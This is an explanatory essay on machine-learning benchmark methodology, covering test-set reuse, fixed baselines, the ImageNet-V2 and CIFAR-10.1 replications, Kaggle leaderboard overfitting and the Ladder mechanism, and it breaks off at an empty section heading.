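# Test-set reuse, fixed baselines and shared training protocols in model comparison

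## What are test-set reuse, baselines and training recipes?

Machine-learning researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled examples split into two parts. They train each model on one part and rank the models by how many examples each gets right in the other, the test set. The best-known benchmark for image classification, the task of naming what a photograph shows, is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 images for scoring. Research groups have scored their models on those same 50,000 images for years and have used the scores to decide what to try next. Because of this practice, called test-set reuse, a higher score may no longer mean a better model.

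Suppose a group publishes a new architecture (the design of a neural network's layers and the connections between them) that scores 81% on ImageNet, against 80% for an older one. Something other than the architecture could explain the one-point gain. The 50,000 images used for scoring may happen to suit the new model, or the group may have had a lucky training run. The group may have tried dozens of settings and kept whichever scored best on those same images. Or it may have trained its model with newer methods than anyone had used on the old one, which can make a large difference. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reports that published accuracies for ResNet-50, a 2015 architecture that still serves as the usual point of comparison, range from 75.2% to 79.5% depending on the paper, a spread more than four times the gain in this example.

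### The parts of a comparison

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit the labels of the training set. A network can do this partly by memorising, so its score on the training images is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Before training begins, the researcher must also choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). The textbook method is to tune these on a further portion of held-back data, the validation set, and to use the test set only once, at the end.

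On ImageNet, by contrast, most researchers both develop and score their models on the official validation set, so *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) treats "validation set" and "test set" as interchangeable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recalls that researchers put the test set on the internet for everyone to use, although statistical theory called for keeping it locked away.

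A training recipe consists of all the settings used to train a network. The original ResNet-50 was trained for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. Wightman and colleagues propose other recipes for the same architecture. One of them, A2, runs for 300 epochs with batches of 2,048 and a learning rate that declines smoothly. It also uses a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into corrections) and a different measure of error, blends pairs of training images, and skips some layers at random during training.

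A baseline is the reference model that a new model is meant to outperform. Researchers who use a fixed baseline keep its architecture and training recipe constant except for one change at a time. A shared training protocol covers every model in the comparison. It can be a single recipe or a common set of rules about what researchers may tune, on which data and with how many tries.

### How precise a test score is

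What researchers want to know is population accuracy, the share of correct answers a model would give on unlimited fresh data from the same source. Nobody can measure it directly, so test accuracy stands in for it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language models, though they hold for any test marked right or wrong. The trick is to imagine that the test questions came at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. Each answer is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p. A single toss has variance p(1 − p), the average of n independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error:

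SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 80% on 50,000 images, p(1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 50,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 79.65% to 80.35%.

The reader of the imaginary paper cares about the difference between two scores, which has its own standard error, √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For scores of 80% and 81%, this is 0.25 points, so a one-point lead is four standard errors. But this standard error is too large, because both models were tested on the same images, and any image that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the gap between them. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference image by image. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 0.18 points, and the lead would be more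 than five standard errors.

Chance in which images were sampled is thus a poor explanation for a one-point lead on 50,000 images, but it becomes a good one on a smaller test set. With 10,000 images and the same two scores, the standard error of the difference is about 0.56 points without the image-by-image correction, so a one-point lead is less than two standard errors.

All this arithmetic is valid only if the model is independent of the test images, meaning that nobody chose anything about it by looking at its results on them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) list common practices that break this condition, including tuning hyperparameters on the held-out set, using it to decide when to stop training, and testing many models on it but reporting only the best. They give the ImageNet competition as an example of such reuse.

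Suppose a hundred models each have a population accuracy of exactly 80%. On 50,000 images, their scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above 80%, or near 80.45%. A researcher who picks that model and applies the formula will report an interval from 80.1% to 80.8%, which excludes the true accuracy of 80%. The model would score about 80% on fresh images. Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but it would not disappear. The formula correctly describes the spread of one score, but it fails here because the researcher chose which score to report after seeing them all.

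If the researcher had fixed the list of a hundred models in advance, a standard correction for multiple tests would make the interval valid again. Dwork and colleagues point out that this kind of correction no longer applies when the choice of the second model depends on the first model's score, and the choice of the third on both scores. People tune networks this way, and a research field works in roughly the same way, since one group's published score shapes the next group's design. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score that comes from choices fitted to one particular test set. Recht and colleagues describe training directly on the test set as its extreme case.

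### Architecture, training and noise

Wightman and colleagues sort the possible explanations for a score into a compact expression:

accuracy = f(architecture, training, noise)

Nobody can compute f, but the expression shows that a difference in accuracy between two papers may have come from any of the three terms. Training means the recipe with all its hyperparameters. Noise means measurement noise, and the three researchers deliberately include in it the overfitting that arises when people pick the best result from a large set of hyperparameters or methods. Adaptive overfitting therefore counts as noise rather than training, even though it enters through the choice of training settings.

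They also measured how much accuracy varies with the seed, a number that fixes the random initial weights and the random order of the training images. They trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with the A2 recipe, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. This variation is separate from the 0.18 points calculated above, because it comes from training and the test images stayed the same. Publishing only the best of the hundred runs would raise the reported accuracy about a quarter of a point above the average without improving the method.

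To test whether the best seed had produced a better network, the team scored all hundred networks again on ImageNet-V2, the 10,000-image replacement test set that Recht and colleagues had built. The two sets of scores agreed only loosely, and a different seed came out on top, so much of the first winner's lead on the original images was luck.

Researchers can address the noise term by repeating the training with different seeds, scoring on a separate dataset, or checking whether the gain carries over to other tasks. None of these addresses the training term. Wightman and colleagues observe that researchers who propose an architecture mostly compare it with numbers from older publications, whose models may have been trained with weaker recipes. Ideally, they would find the best recipe for each architecture and compare the results, but nobody has the time or computing power for that, so the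 practical substitute is to use the same recipe for both.

### Two separate failures

*Are We Learning Yet?*, a much wider 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues, makes the same division. It classifies the evaluation faults found by 107 survey papers from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and other fields. It first separates internal validity (whether a comparison is sound on its own benchmark) from external validity (whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other problems). Under internal validity it lists four kinds of fault: differences between implementations of the same method, errors in building the test set, overfitting from test-set reuse, and comparison with inadequate baselines.

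Test-set reuse and inadequate baselines have separate entries, and the evidence of harm is stronger for baselines. Liao and colleagues report "little-to-no overfitting" on popular benchmarks even after a decade of reuse. They call this surprising, and base it partly on the work of Recht and colleagues. They add that the studies deal mostly with classification and that other kinds of task may suffer more. Inadequate baselines, by contrast, have undermined many reported improvements. In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of an old and simple method, matrix factorisation, outperformed all the newer ones. In metric learning, where a network learns to place similar items close together, several teams repeated the comparisons with the same network, the same optimiser and the same computing budget for tuning. The differences between the best methods shrank to almost nothing. Most of the apparent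 progress had come from better underlying networks and from unequal tuning, because researchers had searched harder for good settings for their own methods than for the rival ones.

The review has a separate entry for ResNet-50 under implementation. In 2018, a collection of training tricks raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by four points, putting it ahead of newer architectures.

The two failures in the imaginary paper have different signs and need different fixes. Suppose first that the group never looked at the test images while designing its model, but trained it with a 2021 recipe and copied the baseline's score from a 2015 paper. The new model would keep roughly the same lead on a fresh test set, because there was no adaptive overfitting. The group's mistake is to credit the architecture with a gain that may have come from the recipe, and only retraining the baseline with the 2021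 recipe can reveal this.

If the group tunes both models on the test set with equal care and the same number of tries, the baseline is fair, but both scores probably overestimate population accuracy. Retraining the baseline again would not lower the scores, but testing both models on new images would show any excess.

The two failures can occur together. If a group tries two hundred configurations of its own model on the test set and only one of the baseline, its model gets a better training recipe and a score more inflated by chance. Giving both models the same number of tries would partly address both problems, which may be why people so often confuse them.

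### The argument for shared recipes

Some researchers go further and present a shared recipe as protection against overfitting. In *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2022) tested several changes to the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and processes them with the type of network that already dominated language processing. They introduced their training procedure with the words "To prevent overfitting, we adopt an existing training setting". The setting was A2, which team members Touvron and Jégou had helped devise for ResNet-50.

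They changed little in the recipe. They lowered the learning rate, using one value for their two smaller models and another for the two larger ones, and adjusted how often training skips a layer for each model. For a second set of baselines, they trained longer and added a component that helps large models. They wrote that they did not expect much overfitting, because they had adjusted few hyperparameters and shared most of them across models. They still scored every baseline on ImageNet-V2 as a separate test set.

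Using an inherited recipe plausibly reduces adaptive overfitting, because it removes most of the choices a researcher would otherwise make by looking at test scores, and each of those choices is a chance to fit the test set. But it doesn't remove any fitting that is already in the recipe. Wightman and colleagues had developed A2 to do well on the same 50,000 ImageNet images. They took precautions, such as searching only a coarse grid of settings and scoring only the final state of each network, but A2 still contains any overfitting their search introduced. Touvron and colleagues had to rely on their second test set to address this.

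The stronger claim that test-set reuse makes fixed baselines and shared protocols necessary needs more support. Reuse would have to inflate scores enough to matter, and inflate some models' scores more than others', since an equal increase for every model would not change the ranking. The shared recipe would also have to suit the models equally well. Wightman and colleagues caution that the best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so even a comparison under identical training can favour one of them.

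## What happened when Recht and colleagues rebuilt two test sets?

Testing the same models on new images that nobody has used for tuning is the direct way to find out whether years of reuse have inflated a benchmark's scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) did this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. They chose it because its makers had documented how they built it, which made a close copy possible. Many groups had also been tuning models on its test set for almost ten years, so adaptive overfitting ought to show up there if anywhere. A year later the same team published a larger study that added ImageNet. All the models lost accuracy on the new images, most by a lot, but their order hardly changed.

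### Building the new test sets

CIFAR-10 dates from 2009. Its makers drew on Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. They paid students to pick pictures for the ten classes, checked the students' choices, and split the result into 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

Recht and colleagues went back to the same collection and traced every CIFAR-10 image to the search word behind it. They needed to match the mix of search words because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a new test set full of airliners would have been a different test. One member of the team then took the student's role and picked about 9,000 candidates, with the existing CIFAR-10 images for each word on screen for comparison. Another took the researcher's role and removed the unclear ones. From the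 rest, they sampled about 2,000 images in the original proportions of search words and removed near-duplicates of anything already in CIFAR-10. They ran no model on the images until the set was complete, and they released it as CIFAR-10.1.

Rebuilding the ImageNet test set took more work. ImageNet's validation images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and its makers had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter them. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for photographs from just after July 2012, when the ImageNet team released the final version of the data. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet, and would then favour images that are easy for such models to classify. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

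Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 images with the name and definition of a class, and clicked on the images that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who clicked on it. The team had mixed some of the original validation images into the grids, so the same workers judged both old and new images. For each class, the team sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency, then drew ten new images in matching proportions. They then inspected every image themselves and replaced the bad ones, which took 33 rounds. The finished set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images.

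### The scores

The team tested 30 models on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 study and 34 in the 2019 study, from simple methods that predate deep networks to the best models of the day. For ImageNet they tested more than sixty. The oldest deep network among them was AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. The team used trained models where they could and otherwise ran the published training code. The table gives selected results from the 2019 study, in per cent.

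| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
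| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet across all models. The team compared the ImageNet drop with past results in the annual ImageNet competition and estimated that it equaled about five years of progress.

The losses were also remarkably regular. A straight line predicts a model's new accuracy from its old one:

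CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 slope was 1.62 in the 2018 study, which included fewer models. Rankings changed little on either test set. On CIFAR-10, none of the 34 models moved more than four places. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but their new scores both round to 72.2%, so this change means little.

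### Three possible causes of a drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write A(S) for a model's accuracy on the original test set S and A(S′) for its accuracy on the new one. Write A(D) and A(D′) for its population accuracy on the two sources from which these sets came. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. (The team wrote it with error rates, which reverses the signs.) A(S) − A(D) is the adaptivity gap, which measures adaptive overfitting. A(D) − A(D′) is the distribution gap, which reflects any systematic difference between the two sources, such as one yielding harder pictures. A(D′) − A(S′) is the generalisation gap, which comes only from chance in which new images the team sampled.

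Every ImageNet model lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on the new test set, too large a drop to be due to chance. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one point either way, and even a 99.99% interval extends only two.

For a single model, only the sum of the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap can be measured. Comparing many models helps distinguish the two, because the models came out over a decade and each built on the published scores of earlier ones. Later models therefore reflect more reuse of the test set, so the adaptivity gap should widen from older models to newer ones. In the extreme case, population accuracy would stop rising while test scores kept going up. On a plot of new accuracy against old, the points would level off, and a one-point gain on the old images would correspond to less than a point on the new ones. A distribution gap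 has no such reason to affect the newest models most. If the new images are simply harder, a method from before the deep-learning era should also lose accuracy on them, and it did.

The fitted slopes are above 1, whereas growing overfitting would push them below 1. By the ImageNet formula, two models that scored 80% and 81% on the old images would score about 68.6% and 69.7% on the new ones, so the better model's lead grows slightly. The lead grows more on CIFAR-10, where models that scored 93% and 97% would score near 84.5% and 91.2%, and a four-point lead becomes almost seven. Some recent improvements were also larger on the new images than on the old ones. Cutout, a training method that blanks out a random square in each training picture, had added 0.12 points to one strong network's original score, but it added about 1.5 points on the new set.

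### How far the slope argument goes

How robust the newer models look depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of errors. Recht and colleagues noted in 2018 that some of the stronger networks made three times as many errors on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones, while simpler networks made 1.7 to 2.3 times as many. The order of the models is the same by either measure, so the ratios don't support the idea that scores level off. But they raise the question of what slope to expect if nobody had overfitted.

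The 2019 study contains a simple model that helps here, though the team offered it only as an illustration. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

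Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Changing the test set changes μ and σ, but accuracy still rises with s, so the ranking stays the same. Applying the inverse of Φ to all the accuracies (a "probit" scale) puts the old and new scores on a straight line. The real ImageNet scores, which range from 21% to 83%, also follow a straight line on this scale, and the fit is better than in plain percentages.

Harder images alone can thus push the slope above 1 in percentage points. A typical older CIFAR-10 network fell from 93% to 85%, a shift of 0.44 on the probit scale. Applying the same shift to every other model predicts 77.7% for cuda-convnet, which scored 77.5%, and 95.6% for the best model, which scored 95.5%. Some models in between did about two points worse than predicted, more than sampling error comfortably explains, but the most recent models don't generally fall short. Because harder images would produce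 a slope above 1 of roughly this size, the slope could hide mild, growing overfitting, but not severe overfitting.

Recht and colleagues pointed out another possibility that their data could not exclude. Reuse of the test set might account for a drop of about the same number of points in every model. A constant drop moves the whole line down without changing its slope or the ranking, and a harder test set can have the same effect. They wrote that telling the two explanations apart would require new images from the same draw as the old ones.

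Some follow-up experiments by Recht and colleagues bear on whether tuning had inflated scores on the old test images. They retrained three CIFAR-10 networks five times each, every time holding back a different fifth of the training images for scoring and training on the rest plus the old test images. If tuning had inflated the old test scores by several points, these networks should have done worse on the held-back images, but they did not. One VGG network, a widely used older design, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five fifths, 93.6% on the original test set and 84.9% on the new one. A similar experiment with ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave the same result. The evidence is imperfect because researchers also tune their settings to fit the training images well, but it makes it hard to believe that tuning caused a large, constant loss of accuracy across models on the new test sets.

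Re-tuning supported the same conclusion. The team searched a grid of learning rates and two other settings for a VGG network and kept the combination that scored best on the new CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on those images rose from 85.3% to 85.8%. If the old settings had been overfitted to the old test images, the new search should have recovered much more of the lost accuracy.

People, however, did not find the new images harder. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for the models in the original and new CIFAR-10 test sets, without knowing which set each image came from. On average, they scored 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images.

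### How the choice of images moved the scores

On ImageNet, the team could remove most of the drop by choosing different images. Average accuracy across the models was 11.8 points lower on the main ImageNet-V2 test set, which matched the original selection frequencies, than on the original test set. The team built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. On the one made of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original. On the one made of the ten most often selected images in each class, it was 2.1 points above the original.

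All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, and workers selected the images in each at an average rate above 70%. Yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest set, about the same as the range across all the post-AlexNet networks in the study. Because the models and their history of tuning are the same in all three cases, a detail of image selection can produce a drop as large as the one on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues took this as support for their leading hypothesis, that the drop came from a distribution gap that human labelling had introduced despite their precautions.

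In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a specific source of bias in the replication. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select an image. Most photographs in the raw Flickr pool are poor examples of their class, while the ImageNet originals had already passed a quality filter. If a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both score 0.75 with ten workers, the Flickr image's score is more likely to overstate how often people in general would select it.

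Their analogy uses two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and the coins in the second are fair. If you flip each coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will come up heads every time. Those ten flips can't distinguish them from the rigged coins, but another ten would.

Engstrom and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate the scale of the bias. They assume mathematically convenient shapes for the two distributions of selection frequency, with parameters α and β, and suppose that n workers judge each image. The "matched" set is then a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and both parameters equal to 2, as in their example, 29% of the new test set would look like the unfiltered Flickr pool. The bias shrinks as more workers judge each image but never disappears entirely.

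They then collected new judgements, showing each image to 40 workers with old and new images mixed together. The ImageNet-V2 images had earlier appeared to have a slightly higher average selection frequency than the originals, but now theirs was clearly lower, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Because they had changed some conditions, such as requiring workers with good records, they also reanalysed Recht and colleagues' raw data. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original judgements per image, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

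The last step was to estimate how the models would have scored on new images whose true selection frequencies matched those of the originals. Simple reweighting with the 40 judgements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for small-sample bias reduced it to 4.6, and a fuller statistical model reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By the last estimate, faulty matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

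This leaves much less room for a constant loss from test-set reuse, because the unexplained 3.6 points include both any adaptive overfitting and any other differences between the two sets. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these effects, and they name further biases that might explain more of the 3.6 points. For example, two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original ImageNet images, but only one group had approved the new ones.

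But the correction also lowered the ImageNet slope for the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, from 1.13 to 1.01, give or take 0.09, so the slope is no longer clearly above 1. At the bottom of that range, a ten-point gain on the old images would correspond to a 9.2-point gain on the new ones, which is compatible with mild overfitting that grows over time. The correction doesn't affect the steeper CIFAR-10 slope, because Recht and colleagues had not matched those images by selection frequency.

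### Test sets from the same draw

Recht and colleagues suggested that makers of future benchmarks hide a second test set for several years to settle such questions. MNIST, a 1994 benchmark of handwritten digits, had one by accident. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the handwriting archive used to make MNIST. They adjusted their image processing until their versions of the known digits matched the published ones almost pixel for pixel. Since the lost digits were prepared in the same way as the released ones, the distribution gap between the two sets should be very small.

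Every kind of model did slightly worse on the lost digits. The error rate of an early convolutional network rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and that of the best model in the study rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. This loss of a few tenths of a point looks like the roughly constant loss that the ImageNet study could not test for. Reuse may not explain all of it, because the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a digit by looking up the most similar training examples and has almost nothing to tune, also rose by about a quarter of a point. The released digits may therefore be a little easier. The ranking of the models barely changed, which Yadav and Bottou attribute to comparing models on the same digits. One of the few swaps involved two modern networks with error rates of 0.37% and 0.41%, which are far too close to tell apart on 10,000 digits.

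Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, creates such pairs of test sets by randomly dividing each competition's test examples into a public and a private part. Entrants aren't told which examples are in which part. They submit predictions for all of them as often as the rules permit, and see only their public score until the end, when the private score decides the winner. The difference between the two scores is therefore a fairly clean measure of adaptive overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

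Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In nearly all of them, public and private scores agreed closely, including one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores diverged in some competitions. In the most popular ones the gap was only about one point, and in one of those the private scores were higher. A stricter statistical test detected more disagreement than chance would produce, most of it among the top entries. They concluded that some overfitting probably occurs but is usually too small to matter.

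Five of the 34 competitions had large gaps, and each had a defect. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. In another, the roughly 4,000 test examples were brain recordings from only seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. In the other three, the public or private part of the test set had only 90, 100 and 209 examples respectively. Roelofs and colleagues suggest, based on the overall pattern, that 10,000 test examples is a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. ImageNet, with 50,000, is well above that, but many specialised benchmarks are not.

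### Language, and a deliberately different ImageNet

Kaggle competitions last only months, and MNIST and ImageNet both consist of images, so Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied SQuAD, a language benchmark that researchers had competed on for nearly four years, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. In SQuAD, a model reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers a question by selecting a span of the text. Its F1 score, out of 100, measures how much the selected words overlap with the answers people gave. The team asked the benchmark's creators for their original code, hired workers under nearly the same conditions, and collected 7,938 new questions on Wikipedia articles from the original list. They then tested more than 100 submitted models on the new questions.

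The average difference was 1.5 points, and 95% of the models came within 2.7 points of their old score. The slope was 0.92, though, and a slope below 1 is what we would expect if better models overfit more. The best model lost 2.7 points and a much weaker one only 0.7. But when members of the team answered questions from both sets, their score also fell by 2.7 points, from 95.1 to 92.4. Overfitting can't explain that drop, so the highest achievable score on the new questions is probably slightly lower, which would affect strong models first.

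Changing the source of the passages lowered scores far more. The models' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews, while human scores fell by at most about three. A model's old score still generally predicted its new one well. One exception was the leading model on SQuAD, which dropped almost ten points on the newspaper articles, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores, and came fifth on the Amazon reviews.

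Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt moved further from the original data with ImageNot (2024). It matches ImageNet in scale, but they chose different classes and took noisily labelled images from the web instead of paying people to check the labels. They also trained the models from scratch on the new data, so the experiment tests whether the architectures that won on ImageNet are better in general or only on ImageNet. The main architectures of the ImageNet years ranked in the same order on both datasets.

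The models in these rankings mostly span years of work and many points of accuracy. The rankings are weaker evidence about two models a few tenths of a point apart, whose order changed on both ImageNet-V2 and the lost MNIST digits. Except on ImageNot, they also compare finished models, so they can't show whether a model won because of its architecture or its training recipe. Within these limits, the studies support Hardt's conclusion in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings tend to replicate on new data, but absolute scores do not. The imaginary paper's 81% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other photographs, but its new model would probably still beat the old one on them.

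## Why has repeated testing caused less overfitting than theory allows?

In theory, a test set can become worthless once people have scored more models on it than it has examples. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that popular datasets have passed this point, given how many models people train on them worldwide. Yet the rebuilt test sets and the Kaggle competitions showed little adaptive overfitting. This is consistent with the theory, which describes the worst that an analyst could do with test scores. Researchers normally use the scores in ways that cause less overfitting. Most explanations of why rely on the same calculation, which counts the different models that the test scores could have led to.

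### Counting possible models

Suppose a researcher writes down a list of M models before anyone has collected the test images. For any one of them, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its accuracy on n test images will differ from its population accuracy by more than ε:

P(|test accuracy − population accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one of the M models is off by more than ε is at most M times as large, since the probability that any of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. Setting this total to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin:

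2M·e^(−2nε²) = 0.05

ε = √(ln(2M/0.05)/(2n))

With 95% probability, all M test scores are within ε of their true values, including the score of whichever model the researcher chooses. The researcher can look at the scores as often as they like before choosing, as long as the chosen model is on the list. The table gives the margin in percentage points.

| Possible models (M) | 50,000 test images | 2,000 test images |
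|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.32 | 6.6 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.61 points for a single model, wider than the 0.35 points that the standard-error formula gives at 80% accuracy, because the inequality holds for any accuracy and involves no approximation.

M affects the margin only through its logarithm, so the margin grows slowly as models are added. Keeping one model's score within a point of its true value takes about 18,400 test images, and doing the same for a million models takes about 87,500. Cutting a million possible models to 64 narrows the margin by a third at any test-set size, which is 0.4 points with 50,000 images and 2.2 points with 2,000. Researchers with small test sets therefore gain most from limiting their choices, for instance by adopting an existing training recipe.

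### When each choice depends on the last score

A researcher who tunes by test score has no such list, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts the models that the researcher might have reached. A score on n images can take n + 1 values, and each value might lead the researcher to try a different next model. After k − 1 scores, there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) candidates for the k-th model. With this count, the formula gives a margin of about 10 points for a hundred models on ImageNet, compared with 0.9 points for a hundred models listed in advance. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the margin scales as √(k/n), whereas for a fixed list it scales as √((log k)/n).

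This margin is only an upper limit, but a determined analyst can get close to it without learning anything about the task. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to do this when every question has two possible answers. The analyst fills in many answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits them all. Each sheet scores about 50%, a little more or less by luck. The analyst keeps the sheets that scored at least 50% and makes a final sheet by taking their majority vote on each question. With 4,000 hidden answers, the kept sheets are right about 50.6% of the time on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. If the analyst submitted 1,000 sheets, the final sheet would score about 61% on the hidden answers but 50% on new questions.

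Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a copy of Kaggle's scoring system, which used 4,000 of 12,000 labels for the public leaderboard. The final submission's public score was badly inflated, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) established the study of such problems, called adaptive data analysis, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They asked how to answer a long series of questions accurately from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. One method is to add a little random noise to every answer, which hides the influence of any single example. With n examples, an efficient method of this kind can answer roughly n² questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved under a standard assumption from cryptography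 that no efficient method can answer substantially more.

The test set must grow roughly with √k to answer k adaptive queries, but only with log k to evaluate k models fixed in advance. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14. The √k rate requires a carefully designed scoring system. When exact accuracies are public, as on ImageNet, the test set must grow in proportion to k in the worst case.

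### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reveals less about the test set. The organiser chooses a step, say half a point. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest half point. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score. If the best score is 80%, submissions that score 60% and 80.3% both get the reply "80%", while one that scores 81.1% gets "81%".

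Accuracy can rise by half a point at most 200 times, however many submissions arrive. Knowing when the record changed and to what value is enough to reconstruct every reply the organiser gave. There are therefore far fewer possible histories, and hence far fewer models the analyst might have reached, than with exact scores. Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test examples, the error in the reported best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely grows with k. The coin-tossing attack also becomes much less effective. Each new record makes it harder for the next random sheet to set another, so k sheets yield only about log k records to combine.

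They also reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from the data. The rankings nearly matched Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. Most of those top submissions were statistically indistinguishable, so the organiser would have withheld little useful information.

ImageNet has no organiser to limit the scores researchers see, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may limit their own use of them. Anyone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is, in effect, following the Ladder's rule. This plausibly describes how research groups learn from each other, since failed ideas rarely lead to published scores. It fits tuning within a group less well, because people there do act on differences of a few tenths of a point. The guarantee also weakens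 when a participant has several accounts, because the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

### Models that make the same mistakes

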